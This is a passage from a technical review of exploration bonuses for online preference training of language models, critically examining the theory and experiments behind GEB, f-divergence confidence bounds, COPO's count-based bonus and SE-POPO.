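The evidence that GEB beats the earlier bonuses is much weaker. The repeated runs did not include SELM, XPO or VPO. On Llama-3, the three versions of GEB lead SELM by only 0.15 to 0.79 points, less than one standard deviation. On Mistral, the arctanh version has exactly the same score as XPO. Such differences are noisy. SELM and XPO use the same bonus according to the paper's formula, yet XPO scores 2.2 points higher than SELM on Mistral and 1.8 points lower on Llama-3.

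A further baseline tests the cancellation directly by using the uncalibrated two-level bonus, which Li and colleagues call the Failed Exploratory Bonus. Under KL, its loss and reported scores are identical to DPO's. Under Hellinger, it scored 1.2 points below f-DPO on Mistral and 2.9 below on Llama-3. Under forward KL, it lost 3.6 points on Mistral but gained 0.6 on Llama-3. Three of the four Hellinger and forward KL results match the prediction that the bonus holds the policy back.

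GEB works with all three penalties, but switching away from KL lowers the win rate more than the bonus raises it. Without any bonus, the win rate on Mistral is 78.4% under KL, 72.7% under Hellinger and 51.1% under forward KL. The best version of GEB raises the forward KL win rate only to 52.8%.

On tests outside the training prompts, Llama-3's results under KL vary with the choice of u. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 25.7%, while GEB has 28.3% with −π, 26.1% with 1/π and 24.9% with arctanh. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, DPO solves 67.6%, while GEB solves 69.2% with −π, 68.4% with 1/π and 71.0% with arctanh. The sampling error on 500 problems is about two points, and there are no repeated runs for these scores.

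### Did the policy explore more?

Li and colleagues plotted the base model's log-likelihood for responses sampled in the last round. All three versions of GEB produced more responses with a low base likelihood than DPO did. This is the paper's most direct sign that the bonus changes what the policy samples. But longer responses also have lower likelihoods, and Li and colleagues don't report response lengths, so part of the shift might come from length.

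The wording was hardly more varied with GEB than with DPO. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. For two-word sequences, it was 0.270 with DPO and 0.269 to 0.274 with GEB. For four-word sequences, it was 0.842 with DPO and 0.842 to 0.845 with GEB. Distinct-n could miss a new approach written in familiar phrases, but these results give little support to the claim of greater diversity.

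They also asked GPT-4 to rate responses from 0 for fully coherent to 3 for complete nonsense. Across the three penalties, DPO's average scores ranged from 1.24 to 1.33 and GEB's from 1.08 to 1.42. GEB evidently did not make the policy write gibberish. However, the average above 1 for ordinary DPO responses suggests that GPT-4 scored rather harshly.

The size of the bonus varies greatly with the choice of u, so Li and colleagues give its usable range as a fraction of the ordinary training loss. Performance was stable when the bonus was between one millionth and one hundredth of that loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the labels, and smaller ones brought results back to the baseline. It is hard to see how a bonus at the low end of this range could steer exploration. For a bonus of −log π and a response with log-likelihood −100, one millionth of the initial DPO loss corresponds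 to a κ of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. With β = 0.1, the initial push from a preference label is then about seven million times as strong as the push from the bonus.

### Tests with rare correct answers

Two smaller experiments test the case that researchers designed these bonuses for. The first simulates a choice among 1,000 possible answers, each with its own parameter, where the best answer starts with a very low probability. In each of 5,000 steps, the policy draws 64 answers and trains on 32 pairs. DPO settled on a worse answer, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. This shows that the bonus can work when probabilities can change independently, but Li and colleagues don't report how often it succeeded over repeated runs.

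The second experiment used mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17K. Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B, the base model, could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000 harder ones. A program checked the answers, and each training pair had one correct and one wrong response. The table shows pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

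| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 | 56.94 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 | 61.87 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 | 62.75 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 | 62.26 |

The average gain of 4.9 to 5.8 points is the largest effect in the paper, and it appears where correct answers are hard to sample, as the theory predicts. But Li and colleagues report no seeds, repeated runs or error bars for this experiment. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is fewer than two problems. The table also leaves out the base model's pass@16, so readers can't tell whether GEB found new solutions or only kept some that DPO training lost.

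The three bonuses also produce very similar gains, although they push in different directions at the start of training. All three add a push against rejected responses. A control run with a penalty on rejected responses that is unrelated to optimism would help show whether the optimism condition matters.

### Confidence bounds under general penalties

In May 2026, the team that had earlier analysed greedy sampling published a guarantee for exploration under penalties other than KL. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study two algorithms for online training. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward function belongs to a known finite set, and that the base model gives every response some probability. Their analysis covers reverse KL, forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a mixture of χ² and KL. It excludes total variation and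 plain χ². Under these two penalties, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, so the formula for that policy may fail.

Their first algorithm returns to explicit uncertainty estimates. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the previous one. The learner fits a reward function to all labels and then adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward. The bonus is large if two candidate reward functions can disagree strongly about the new response while agreeing on the comparisons already made:

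uncertainty = largest value of (disagreement on the new pair) / √(ξ + sum of squared disagreements on past pairs),

where ξ is a small positive constant. The algorithm multiplies this by a confidence factor and caps the result at 1. Unlike the constant c(x), this bonus differs between responses to the same prompt, so it can't cancel. In the earlier two-answer example, comparing B with itself never reduces the uncertainty about A, so A keeps a large bonus and the policy soon tries it.

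Wu and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to

(1/β) · C · d · log(NT/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and d, called the Eluder dimension, measures how often new comparisons can still surprise the learner. For linear rewards d itself grows roughly as log T, so the bound is closer to (log T)². The dependence on β is far better than in the same team's bound for greedy sampling. At β = 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of 2.7 × 10⁴³.

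The constant C depends on the penalty. It is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for the mixture of χ² and KL, and at least 1 for forward KL. For forward KL, C is by definition the largest factor by which any candidate policy raises a response's likelihood above the base model's. If one of these policies makes an answer with base probability 0.001 almost certain, C is close to 1,000. The guarantee under forward KL is therefore weak when the base model rarely produces good answers. For any penalty, the learner must also search the set of reward functions in every round for the largest disagreement, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can be computationally demanding.

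Their second algorithm avoids this search by changing how it samples. An error in the estimated reward changes some response probabilities more than others, and the algorithm favours responses whose probability is most sensitive to such errors. It calls on three sampling distributions:

1. The main distribution, π′, is proportional to this sensitivity.
2. A second, π⁺, multiplies π′ by exp(r), which favours responses with a high estimated reward.
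3. A third, π⁻, multiplies π′ by exp(−r), which favours responses with a low one.

In each round, the algorithm draws either both responses from π′ or one each from π⁺ and π⁻. Under the formula for the mixing probability, it uses the second option in at least half of the rounds.

Under reverse KL, the usual penalty, the sensitivity of a response is proportional to its current probability, so π′ is the current policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the other two distributions can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 2.7. An answer with probability one in a million therefore remains almost impossible to sample, and the rule does little to solve the problem of rare good answers.

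The guarantee for this algorithm has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall eventually decreases in proportion to 1/T. With 25 reward parameters, the chance that the shortfall exceeds twice the theorem's basic scale is at most about 2% in the limit. But the result holds only as T goes to infinity, and it doesn't specify how many rounds are needed before it applies. It also doesn't bound the shortfall in the early phase, when the learner may not yet have produced a good answer.

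Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms only in simulations with ten possible answers and linear rewards. The second algorithm performed better than the first, and greedy sampling without any bonus was competitive. They attribute greedy sampling's performance to the randomness that the regularised policy keeps, which provides a lot of exploration when there are only ten answers to try.

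## Count-based bonuses: COPO

Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO) estimates how often similar responses have appeared and gives rarer ones a larger bonus. XPO, SELM, VPO and GEB instead use likelihoods to approximate what has already appeared in training. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive COPO's bonus from a confidence bound and compare the method with DPO and SELM.

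### Why exact counts fail for text

The classical count-based bonus is the margin 1/√N from the earlier two-option example, where N is the number of times the learner has tried an option. The bonus uses a square root because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) call such counts fundamental to most theoretical results on exploration, but of little direct use in large problems, where a learner rarely meets the same situation twice.

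Exact repeats are especially rare in text. Even a very predictable response, with a hundred tokens of probability 0.9 each, would appear about once in 38,000 samples on average. Almost every possible response therefore has N = 0, so the count can't distinguish a new approach from a trivial rewording or gibberish.

A further problem is that exact counts treat a reworded solution as new. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in tree search, which builds solutions step by step and uses counts to decide which partial solution to extend. In one example, the search has explored a solution by substitution eight times when it finds the same derivation in different words and a solution by a different method. Exact counts treat these two as equally new. The paper also proves that, in a simple choice problem where every inferior strategy has m interchangeable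 wordings, a learner that counts each wording separately loses m times as much reward in the long run as one that shares the count across wordings, because the first learner has to rule out each inferior strategy m times.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replace N with a pseudo-count N̂, which they derive from a density model. Such a model gives each item a probability and learns from the items it sees. Let ρ be the probability of an item before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model behaves as though it had seen the item N̂ times in a total of n̂ observations, then

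ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving these two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a model with four possible labels, each starting with a count of one. If two of the first six observations are of label A, ρ is 3/10, and one more observation of A would raise it to 4/11. The formula then gives N̂ = 3, which is the two observations of A plus its starting count of one, and the bonus is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

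The formula becomes more useful when the model generalises. Two items that the model has never seen can have the same probability, say 0.01, but different pseudo-counts. If training on the first raises its probability only to 0.0109, its pseudo-count is about 11, because the model had already learned most of what it needed from similar items. If training on the second raises its probability to 0.1, its pseudo-count is 0.1. Likelihood alone therefore doesn't show how novel an item is.

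This is the first reason a language model's own likelihood can't simply replace ρ. The base model never changes, so ρ′ equals ρ and every response has an infinite pseudo-count. The policy does change, but DPO lowers the likelihood of rejected responses, and the formula gives a negative count when a response becomes less likely after training.

Training a separate density model to estimate counts is possible but awkward. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski et al., 2017) lists three requirements: the model must train exactly once on each item, in order; an item's probability must rise when the model trains on it; and the effect of each further item must shrink in proportion to 1/n. These are hard to meet because neural networks usually train on shuffled batches, with learning rates chosen for other reasons. Ostrovski and colleagues made the method work for video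 games by setting negative changes in probability to zero and scaling positive ones down over time. Bai and colleagues rule it out for language models because training a density model on prompts and responses takes a lot of compute, and the effect of a single response is hard to measure.

Response length would also distort the pseudo-count. When ρ and ρ′ are both tiny, N̂ is approximately 1/(eᵍ − 1), where g is the rise in the item's log-likelihood. Suppose one training step raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 100-token response then has g = 1 and a pseudo-count of 0.58, while a 1,000-token response has g = 10 and a pseudo-count of 0.00005. The longer response appears far more novel, although the model learned the same amount per token.

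### The confidence bound

COPO's theory assumes that the reward is linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ is a vector of d known features and θ is an unknown vector of coefficients. The argument has four steps:

1. Fit an estimate θ̂ to the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Summarise the data in a matrix A. Each comparison adds the product vvᵀ, where v = φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l), and a small multiple λ of the identity matrix makes A invertible.
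3. With high probability, the true θ lies in the set where √((θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂)) is at most ξ. The radius ξ depends on the number of labels, the number of features and the scale of the reward.
4. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most favourable θ in this set gives the policy an average reward of θ̂·φ̄ + ξ√(φ̄ᵀA⁻¹φ̄).

The square root in the last step is the confidence term. It is large when the policy produces responses with features on which the labels provide little information. Bai and colleagues choose the policy that maximises this optimistic reward minus the KL penalty, and state that total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Unlike VPO's bound, theirs has no factor exponential in 1/β, but it has a factor of 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest allowed length of θ. This factor is about 5 at B = 1 and about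 150 at B = 5.

### From the bound to counts

To obtain counts, Bai and colleagues consider a finite set of prompts and responses and give each prompt–response pair its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. If A were a diagonal matrix with entries N(x,y) + λ, the confidence term for a single pair would be 1/√(N(x,y) + λ). Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had proved this for one pair at a time.

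The COPO paper states the result for a whole policy. It sets the confidence term equal to the average of 1/√(N(x,y) + λ) over the policy's responses, and Bai and colleagues kept the equality in the version published at ICLR 2025. But the equality doesn't hold in general. For one prompt and a diagonal A, the two quantities are

√( Σ π(y|x)²/(N(x,y) + λ) ) and Σ π(y|x)/√(N(x,y) + λ).

The first is the length of the average vector, and the second is the average of the vectors' lengths. By the triangle inequality, the first can't exceed the second, and the two are equal only if the policy always writes the same response. With 100 equally likely responses and N + λ = 1 for each, the first is 0.1 and the second is 1. Under this assumption about A, the count bonus is still optimistic, but it can greatly overstate the uncertainty.

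COPO's matrix, however, contains differences between responses, so it isn't a table of counts. Suppose the oracle has compared answers A and B to one prompt 100 times, and λ = 1. The count bonus for A is 1/√101, or 0.10, while the confidence term for a policy that always writes A is 0.71. The count bonus is therefore not an upper bound on the confidence term. Further comparisons of A and B hardly change the confidence term, because they measure only the difference between the two answers' rewards, not the level.

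The regret proof has the same problem. It requires the squared confidence terms to sum to at most a multiple of log T, but in this example each square stays above a fixed positive value, so the sum grows in proportion to T. Measuring uncertainty about the difference between A and B would avoid the problem, since that uncertainty is only 0.10 after 100 comparisons. The theorem may therefore be repairable, but the current proof doesn't establish it. COPO borrows the form of count bonuses, which have good support in other problems.

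### What the objective does

COPO trains the policy to maximise

−L_DPO(π) + κ · E[1/√(N(x,y) + λ)],

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The gradient of the second part is

κ · E[∇ log π(y|x)/√(N(x,y) + λ)],

so training raises the likelihood of sampled responses, and by more when the count is low. Bai and colleagues rewrite this as an average over the reference model's responses, each weighted by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the implied reward. They conclude that the bonus favours responses with both a high reward and a low count. As with SELM, though, the weight is just π/π_ref, which converts one average into the other. The implied reward has no influence beyond its effect on how often the policy writes a response.

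In the earlier example, the policy gives a common answer probability 0.90, an uncommon one 0.099 and a nonsensical one 0.001. If it has written them 900, 99 and 1 times, their bonuses are about 0.03, 0.10 and 1. With a separate logit for each answer, the average push on a logit is κπ_j times the amount by which that answer's bonus exceeds the policy's average bonus. The push is −0.0069κ for the common answer, +0.0059κ for the uncommon one and +0.0010κ for the nonsensical one. The uncommon answer therefore gains most from the first step, whereas XPO's average push is zero until the labels have moved the policy.

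This result depends on λ when a response has never appeared. COPO uses λ = 0.01, so an exact count of zero would give a bonus of 10. If the nonsensical answer in the example hadn't yet appeared, its logit would rise twice as fast as the uncommon answer's.

The original optimistic objective has a KL penalty on every response the policy might write, but the DPO loss that replaces this objective constrains only the responses in labelled pairs. If no label or shared parameter constrains the policy, the policy that exactly maximises COPO's objective puts all its probability on the responses with the lowest counts, however implausible they are. In practice, the policy almost never samples gibberish, so gradient steps do little to make it more likely.

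### The coin-flipping network

COPO estimates its counts with the method from *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023). Each time an item appears, the method gives it a random label of +1 or −1. Suppose an item appears four times and gets the labels +1, −1, +1 and +1. Their average is 0.5, and the square of that average is 1/4, which here equals one over the count.

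Of the 16 possible sequences of four labels, 2 have all labels equal and a squared average of 1, 8 have three labels of one kind and a squared average of 1/4, and 6 are evenly split and have a squared average of 0. The mean squared average over all 16 is again 1/4. For N sightings, the mean is 1/N because it equals the variance of an average of N independent coin flips.

A network then learns to predict the labels from the item by minimising the squared error. It can't predict coin flips, so its best output for an item is the average of that item's labels. The square of this output estimates 1/N, and its absolute value estimates the bonus 1/√N. Each sighting gets several labels, and the network has one output for each, which reduces the noise. COPO uses 20 labels per sighting, so after four sightings the estimate of 1/N would typically be within about 0.07 of 0.25. The network can train on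 shuffled batches and doesn't need to produce probabilities.

Lobel and colleagues compared the estimates with true counts in a simple maze game. The coin-flipping network predicted the bonus accurately, while a neural density model gave the same bonus to places the learner had visited once and places it had visited 25 times.

COPO's input is the last hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers that a frozen language model computes after reading the prompt and response. A small network with layers of 32 and 20 units turns this vector into the 20 outputs. Responses with similar vectors get similar outputs and so share their counts. Whether this groups responses by approach, topic, style or length depends on what the vector represents. Bai and colleagues don't check the pseudo-counts against any independent measure of similarity.

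Later work gives some evidence that hidden states can be useful for this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attached a coin-flipping layer to a model's hidden states and used its pseudo-counts in tree search. With the model held fixed, replacing exact counts with these pseudo-counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Their method scores individual tokens and keeps only stretches that look unfamiliar. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, apply a similar filter because they expect a bonus on every token to cause aimless exploration. COPO instead represents the whole response with a single vector, so it could easily miss a new step in the middle of a long answer.

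Lobel and colleagues found that the network tends to give items unlike anything in its training data a bonus near 0, when it should be near 1. They correct this by adding the output of a second, frozen network with random weights, scaled so that an unfamiliar item starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. Bai and colleagues describe no such correction. Without it, COPO may give no bonus to a truly unfamiliar response. That would reduce the risk of rewarding gibberish, but it would also fail to reward some of the answers the bonus is meant to find.

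Bai and colleagues considered random network distillation, which measures novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network. They rejected it because its bonus has no proven relation to a count. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) later applied random network distillation to language models' hidden states and found it especially effective, although other novelty bonuses also helped. An exact link to counts may therefore matter less in practice than COPO's derivation suggests.

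### Results on Zephyr and Llama-3

Bai and colleagues used the same set-up as Zhang and colleagues did for SELM. The small PairRM model was the labeller, and each of the three rounds used a new third of the UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each round, and the uncorrected win rate and MT-Bench score after the last round. The DPO and SELM figures match those in the SELM paper.

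| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Uncorrected, round 3 | MT-Bench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 | 19.88 | 7.46 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 | 21.05 | 7.61 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.43 | 27.21 | 26.91 | 23.60 | 7.79 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 | 32.18 | 8.18 |
| Llama-3, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 | 34.78 | 8.25 |
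| Llama-3, COPO | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 | 32.94 | 8.32 |

On Zephyr, COPO's best score is 27.21, 5.0 points above DPO's best and 3.0 above SELM's. Its lead over DPO is larger than the 3 to 4 points that such win rates can vary between random seeds, according to Xie and colleagues. On Llama-3, COPO finishes 2.4 points above DPO and only 0.9 above SELM, and its uncorrected win rate is 1.8 points below SELM's.

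Most of COPO's advantage over DPO must come from the bonus's direct effect on training or from other differences between the runs, rather than from exploration producing better data. In round one, the starting model writes the new responses before any training with the bonus, so the bonus can't have improved them. Yet COPO already leads DPO by 5.9 points on Zephyr and 2.8 on Llama-3 after that round, and both leads are smaller after round three.

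COPO's training differed from the baselines' in at least one large way. Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, while the baselines updated all the weights. They present this as evidence that COPO works with less computation. But LoRA also limits how far a model can drift, which could itself improve the results. On GSM8K, the Zephyr model started at 47.2% and scored 47.0% after COPO, compared with 43.2% after DPO and 43.8% after SELM. A DPO run with LoRA and no bonus would have separated the effect of LoRA from that of the bonus, but the paper doesn't include one.

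The sampling method also allowed little exploration. Bai and colleagues generated responses at temperature 0, so the model always took the most likely token. If the bonus raises an uncommon answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, a model that samples this way will normally still write the common answer. Bai and colleagues themselves note that a deterministic policy would not increase data coverage from one round to the next. With one response per prompt, every exact count is 1, so differences in the bonus come entirely from how the network generalises.

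Temperature 0 may reverse the effect of the bonus. The gradient is correct for responses drawn at random from the policy, because any part of the bonus that is equal for all responses then has no effect on average. If training computes the gradient on the stored temperature-0 responses, the bonus always raises the likelihood of an answer the policy already favoured, though by more if the network scores it as novel. The paper says that the network scores "sampled" responses during this stage, but does not say whether training draws new ones.

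### The bonus weight and the length of answers

The sweep of the bonus weight, which Bai and colleagues ran on Llama-3, gives these length-controlled win rates:

| κ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.89 | 33.18 | 33.76 |
| 0.1 | 33.68 | 34.30 | 35.54 |
| 0.5 | 33.70 | 34.61 | 34.82 |

Raising κ from 0.01 to 0.1 improves the final score by 1.8 points, and the improvement grows from round to round. We would expect this pattern if the exploration were useful, but it is within the likely variation between seeds. In round one, the run with κ = 0.01 is already 2.0 points above DPO, and a bonus ten times larger adds only another 0.8. This again suggests something other than the bonus accounts for part of the lead. COPO's largest gains are on Zephyr, where Bai and colleagues used the smaller κ, 0.01.

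The COPO paper also plots the average bonus during training. With a large κ, the bonus is high in the first two rounds and falls in the third, which the paper interprets as early exploration followed by convergence. But this plot measures novelty with the same network that supplies the bonus, and the paper reports no separate measure of how varied the responses are.

On Zephyr, COPO's average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters in the last round. The uncorrected win rate rose by 1.0 points, while the length-controlled rate fell by 0.3. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer answers because these can be novel compared with earlier ones, and they propose adding a method to control length. This explanation is plausible but not well established, since DPO's answers on Zephyr also grew over the three rounds, to 1,717 characters, and COPO's answers on Llama-3 became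 slightly shorter.

### Less data and a stronger labeller

The best evidence for COPO comes from a test with only 20% of UltraFeedback. Llama-3 started with a length-controlled win rate of 22.92%. After three rounds, DPO reached 28.16%, SELM 29.25% and COPO 31.80%. COPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.7 points in round one to 2.1 in round two and 3.6 in round three, as expected if the bonus gradually improves the data. However, these results come from a single run, and the lead is about the size of the variation between seeds.

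Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they extended the bonus to KTO, which learns from judgements of single responses as good or bad. The bonus raised the win rate by 2.1 points in the first round but by only 1.2 points in the third (from 35.90 to 37.10).

Sampling more responses is a simple alternative to the bonus. In another test on Llama-3, Bai and colleagues used a version of online DPO that draws five responses and keeps the best. It scored 34.12, compared with 33.17 for ordinary online DPO and 35.54 for COPO. Sampling five responses takes more computation than calculating the bonus, but it doesn't require a count.

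The choice of labeller made a larger difference than the choice of bonus. Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised SELM's win rate on Llama-3 from 34.67 to 39.21 and COPO's from 35.54 to 41.78, widening COPO's lead from 0.9 to 2.6 points. Bai and colleagues attribute this to COPO's wider range of responses, which a labeller must be able to judge accurately. This explanation fits the earlier concern that exploration can lead a policy toward responses its reward model overrates, but it remains a conjecture without a measure of diversity or repeated runs.

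## Bonuses based on uncertainty about comparisons: SE-POPO and DEPO

COPO's proof fails because its uncertainty term concerns single responses, while preference labels give information only about the difference between two. Two other methods base their bonuses on comparisons. SE-POPO (February 2025) rewards the policy for its estimated chance of beating a chosen opponent. DEPO (May 2026) measures how well past comparisons cover the difference between two responses.

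### Why one-sided comparisons teach little

Suppose the base model's usual response has reward 0, and the policy can write either a good response with reward 5 or a better one with reward 6. Both nearly always beat the usual response, so it takes about 2,000 comparisons for each to separate their win rates by two standard errors. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time, and it takes only about 15 comparisons to separate that rate from 50% by the same margin.

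*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to this effect. The proofs of those guarantees bound the error in predicted preferences, then convert it into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic function, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0, 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so the conversion multiplies the error by 4, about 150 and about 22,000 respectively. The factor exp(2R_max) in XPO's guarantee has the same origin and is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5.

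*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that the delay can be real, and not just the result of a loose proof. In its example, a bad answer has reward 0, a good one has reward R − 2 and the best has reward R. The base model gives the good and best answers a probability of 1/κ each, so when it supplies the second response, that response is nearly always the bad answer. As long as the policy's answer keeps winning, an optimistic learner assigns the highest possible reward to both the good and the best answer and splits its probability evenly between them. At β = 0.1, this split leaves the objective about 0.93 below its maximum. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a shortfall of at least 0.01 persists for the smaller of κ and exp(R)/2 rounds. With R = 10 and κ = 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds.

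Drawing both responses from the current policy, as VPO does, can also fail. In a second example, an early policy misses the best answer and produces two poor ones, and comparing them gives no information about how either ranks against the best. At β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, this has at least a 16% chance of lasting for about 11,000 rounds. The example requires a calibration distribution that puts more than half its weight on the best answer, so it doesn't cover the usual choice of calibrating on the base model.

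Li and Yan propose comparing each new policy with the previous one and recalibrating every round. Their regret bound has no exponential factor and grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1. But the bound covers only a single prompt and grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible answers, which makes it useless for text.

### SE-POPO: a bonus for beating an opponent that improves

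Chen and colleagues start by measuring regret in preferences. For an opponent's response y′, the preference regret of the policy's response y is

P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′),

where y* comes from the optimal policy. If the opponent has reward 0, a response with reward 5 has a preference regret of only 0.4 percentage points when the best response has reward 6. Against an opponent with reward 5, the regret is 23 points. Low preference regret therefore implies high reward only if the opponent is good.

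The inner routine, POPO, keeps the opponent, called the sampler, fixed. It looks for a reward function that fits the labels and under which the matching policy would often beat the sampler. With DPO's substitution, this means minimising

L_DPO(π) − α · E[σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))],

where y comes from the policy and y′ from the sampler. The bonus depends only on a difference in implied rewards, so a constant shift cancels and the method needs no calibration step. The average is also at most 1. Once a win is nearly certain, raising the estimated reward further gains almost nothing.

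The full algorithm, SE-POPO, repeats this routine:

1. Use the base model as the first sampler.
2. Run POPO for T rounds, each time comparing a response from the policy with one from the sampler.
3. Make the resulting policy the next sampler and start again, for about R_max repetitions.

Even a weak sampler allows some progress. Suppose the best answer has reward 5, the base model's answers have reward 0, and T rounds reduce the preference regret to 20 percentage points. The best answer beats the first sampler 99% of the time, so the new policy beats it 79% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of about 1.3. When that policy becomes the sampler, the best answer beats it 97% of the time and the next policy 77%, which raises the reward to 2.6. A third repetition raises it to 3.5.

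Preference regret bounds the shortfall in reward more tightly when the sampler's response is nearly as good as the policy's. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy's response is at most 1 better in reward than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its preference regret. Such a response beats the sampler's at most 73% of the time, so if the best response beats it more than 80% of the time, the preference regret is already noticeable. The regret is also noticeable if the policy's response wins less than 45% of the time, because the best response wins at least half. In the remaining case, both responses' reward gaps to the sampler's lie where the logistic curve is steep.

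### What the guarantee requires

The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward is, up to logarithms, proportional to

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ the permitted chance of failure and d the number of features in which preference probabilities are assumed to be linear. For a reward range of 5, R_max⁷ is 78,125, whereas the corresponding factor for XPO is about 485 million. An appendix replaces linearity with a more general measure of complexity, though nobody knows its value for a language model. (The theorem for POPO prints a bonus weight that shrinks as T grows. The proof needs roughly its inverse, which grows as √T.)

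The guarantee also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which for 10,000 rounds means well below 0.01, because it includes an error term equal to β times the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the base model. If the optimal policy always produces a response whose base log-likelihood is −100, that divergence is 100. At β = 0.1, the error term is 10 per round, although preference regret can never exceed 1 per round.

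### SE-POPO in practice

Computing the bonus exactly means generating new responses during every gradient step, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow. Reweighting stored responses instead gave very poor results. They therefore dropped the policy's half of the difference and kept

α · E[σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))],

which training increases. This is close to XPO's bonus: it lowers the likelihood of the sampler's responses, with a push that fades as the implied reward falls far below zero. They prove that the change alters the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence like the one above. For a response with log-likelihood −100 and β = 0.1, the limit is 5, which guarantees nothing about a bonus that lies between 0 and 1.

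The experiments also omitted the improving sampler. SE-POPO and the baselines all drew both responses from the current policy, so the comparison tests only the form of the bonus. The base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, and a reward model of the same size labelled the pairs. The table shows results after three rounds at β = 0.1. The first two columns are win rates judged by the training oracle, and the third is the usual length-controlled win rate.

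| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues consider the first two columns the most informative, because in practice the same judges usually supply the training and test feedback. In those columns, SE-POPO leads DPO by about 1 point and XPO by 0.3 to 0.6. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it leads DPO by 4.0 points and XPO by 1.9, but these are single runs, and Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights from five values based on AlpacaEval performance. Averaged over nine academic benchmarks, all three methods score between 59.0 and 59.1.

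The two bonuses also differed in strength. At the start of training, SE-POPO's bonus lowered a response's log-likelihood with a gradient weight of αβ/4, or 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for XPO's. They may also have acted on different responses. According to the appendix, the preferred response stood in for the policy's own, and SE-POPO's bonus was applied to the other one, while the XPO baseline lowered the likelihood of the response in the policy's position. If the code followed this literally, XPO penalised preferred responses while SE-POPO penalised rejected ones. Li and colleagues found with GEB that restricting a bonus to rejected responses improves win rates by itself.

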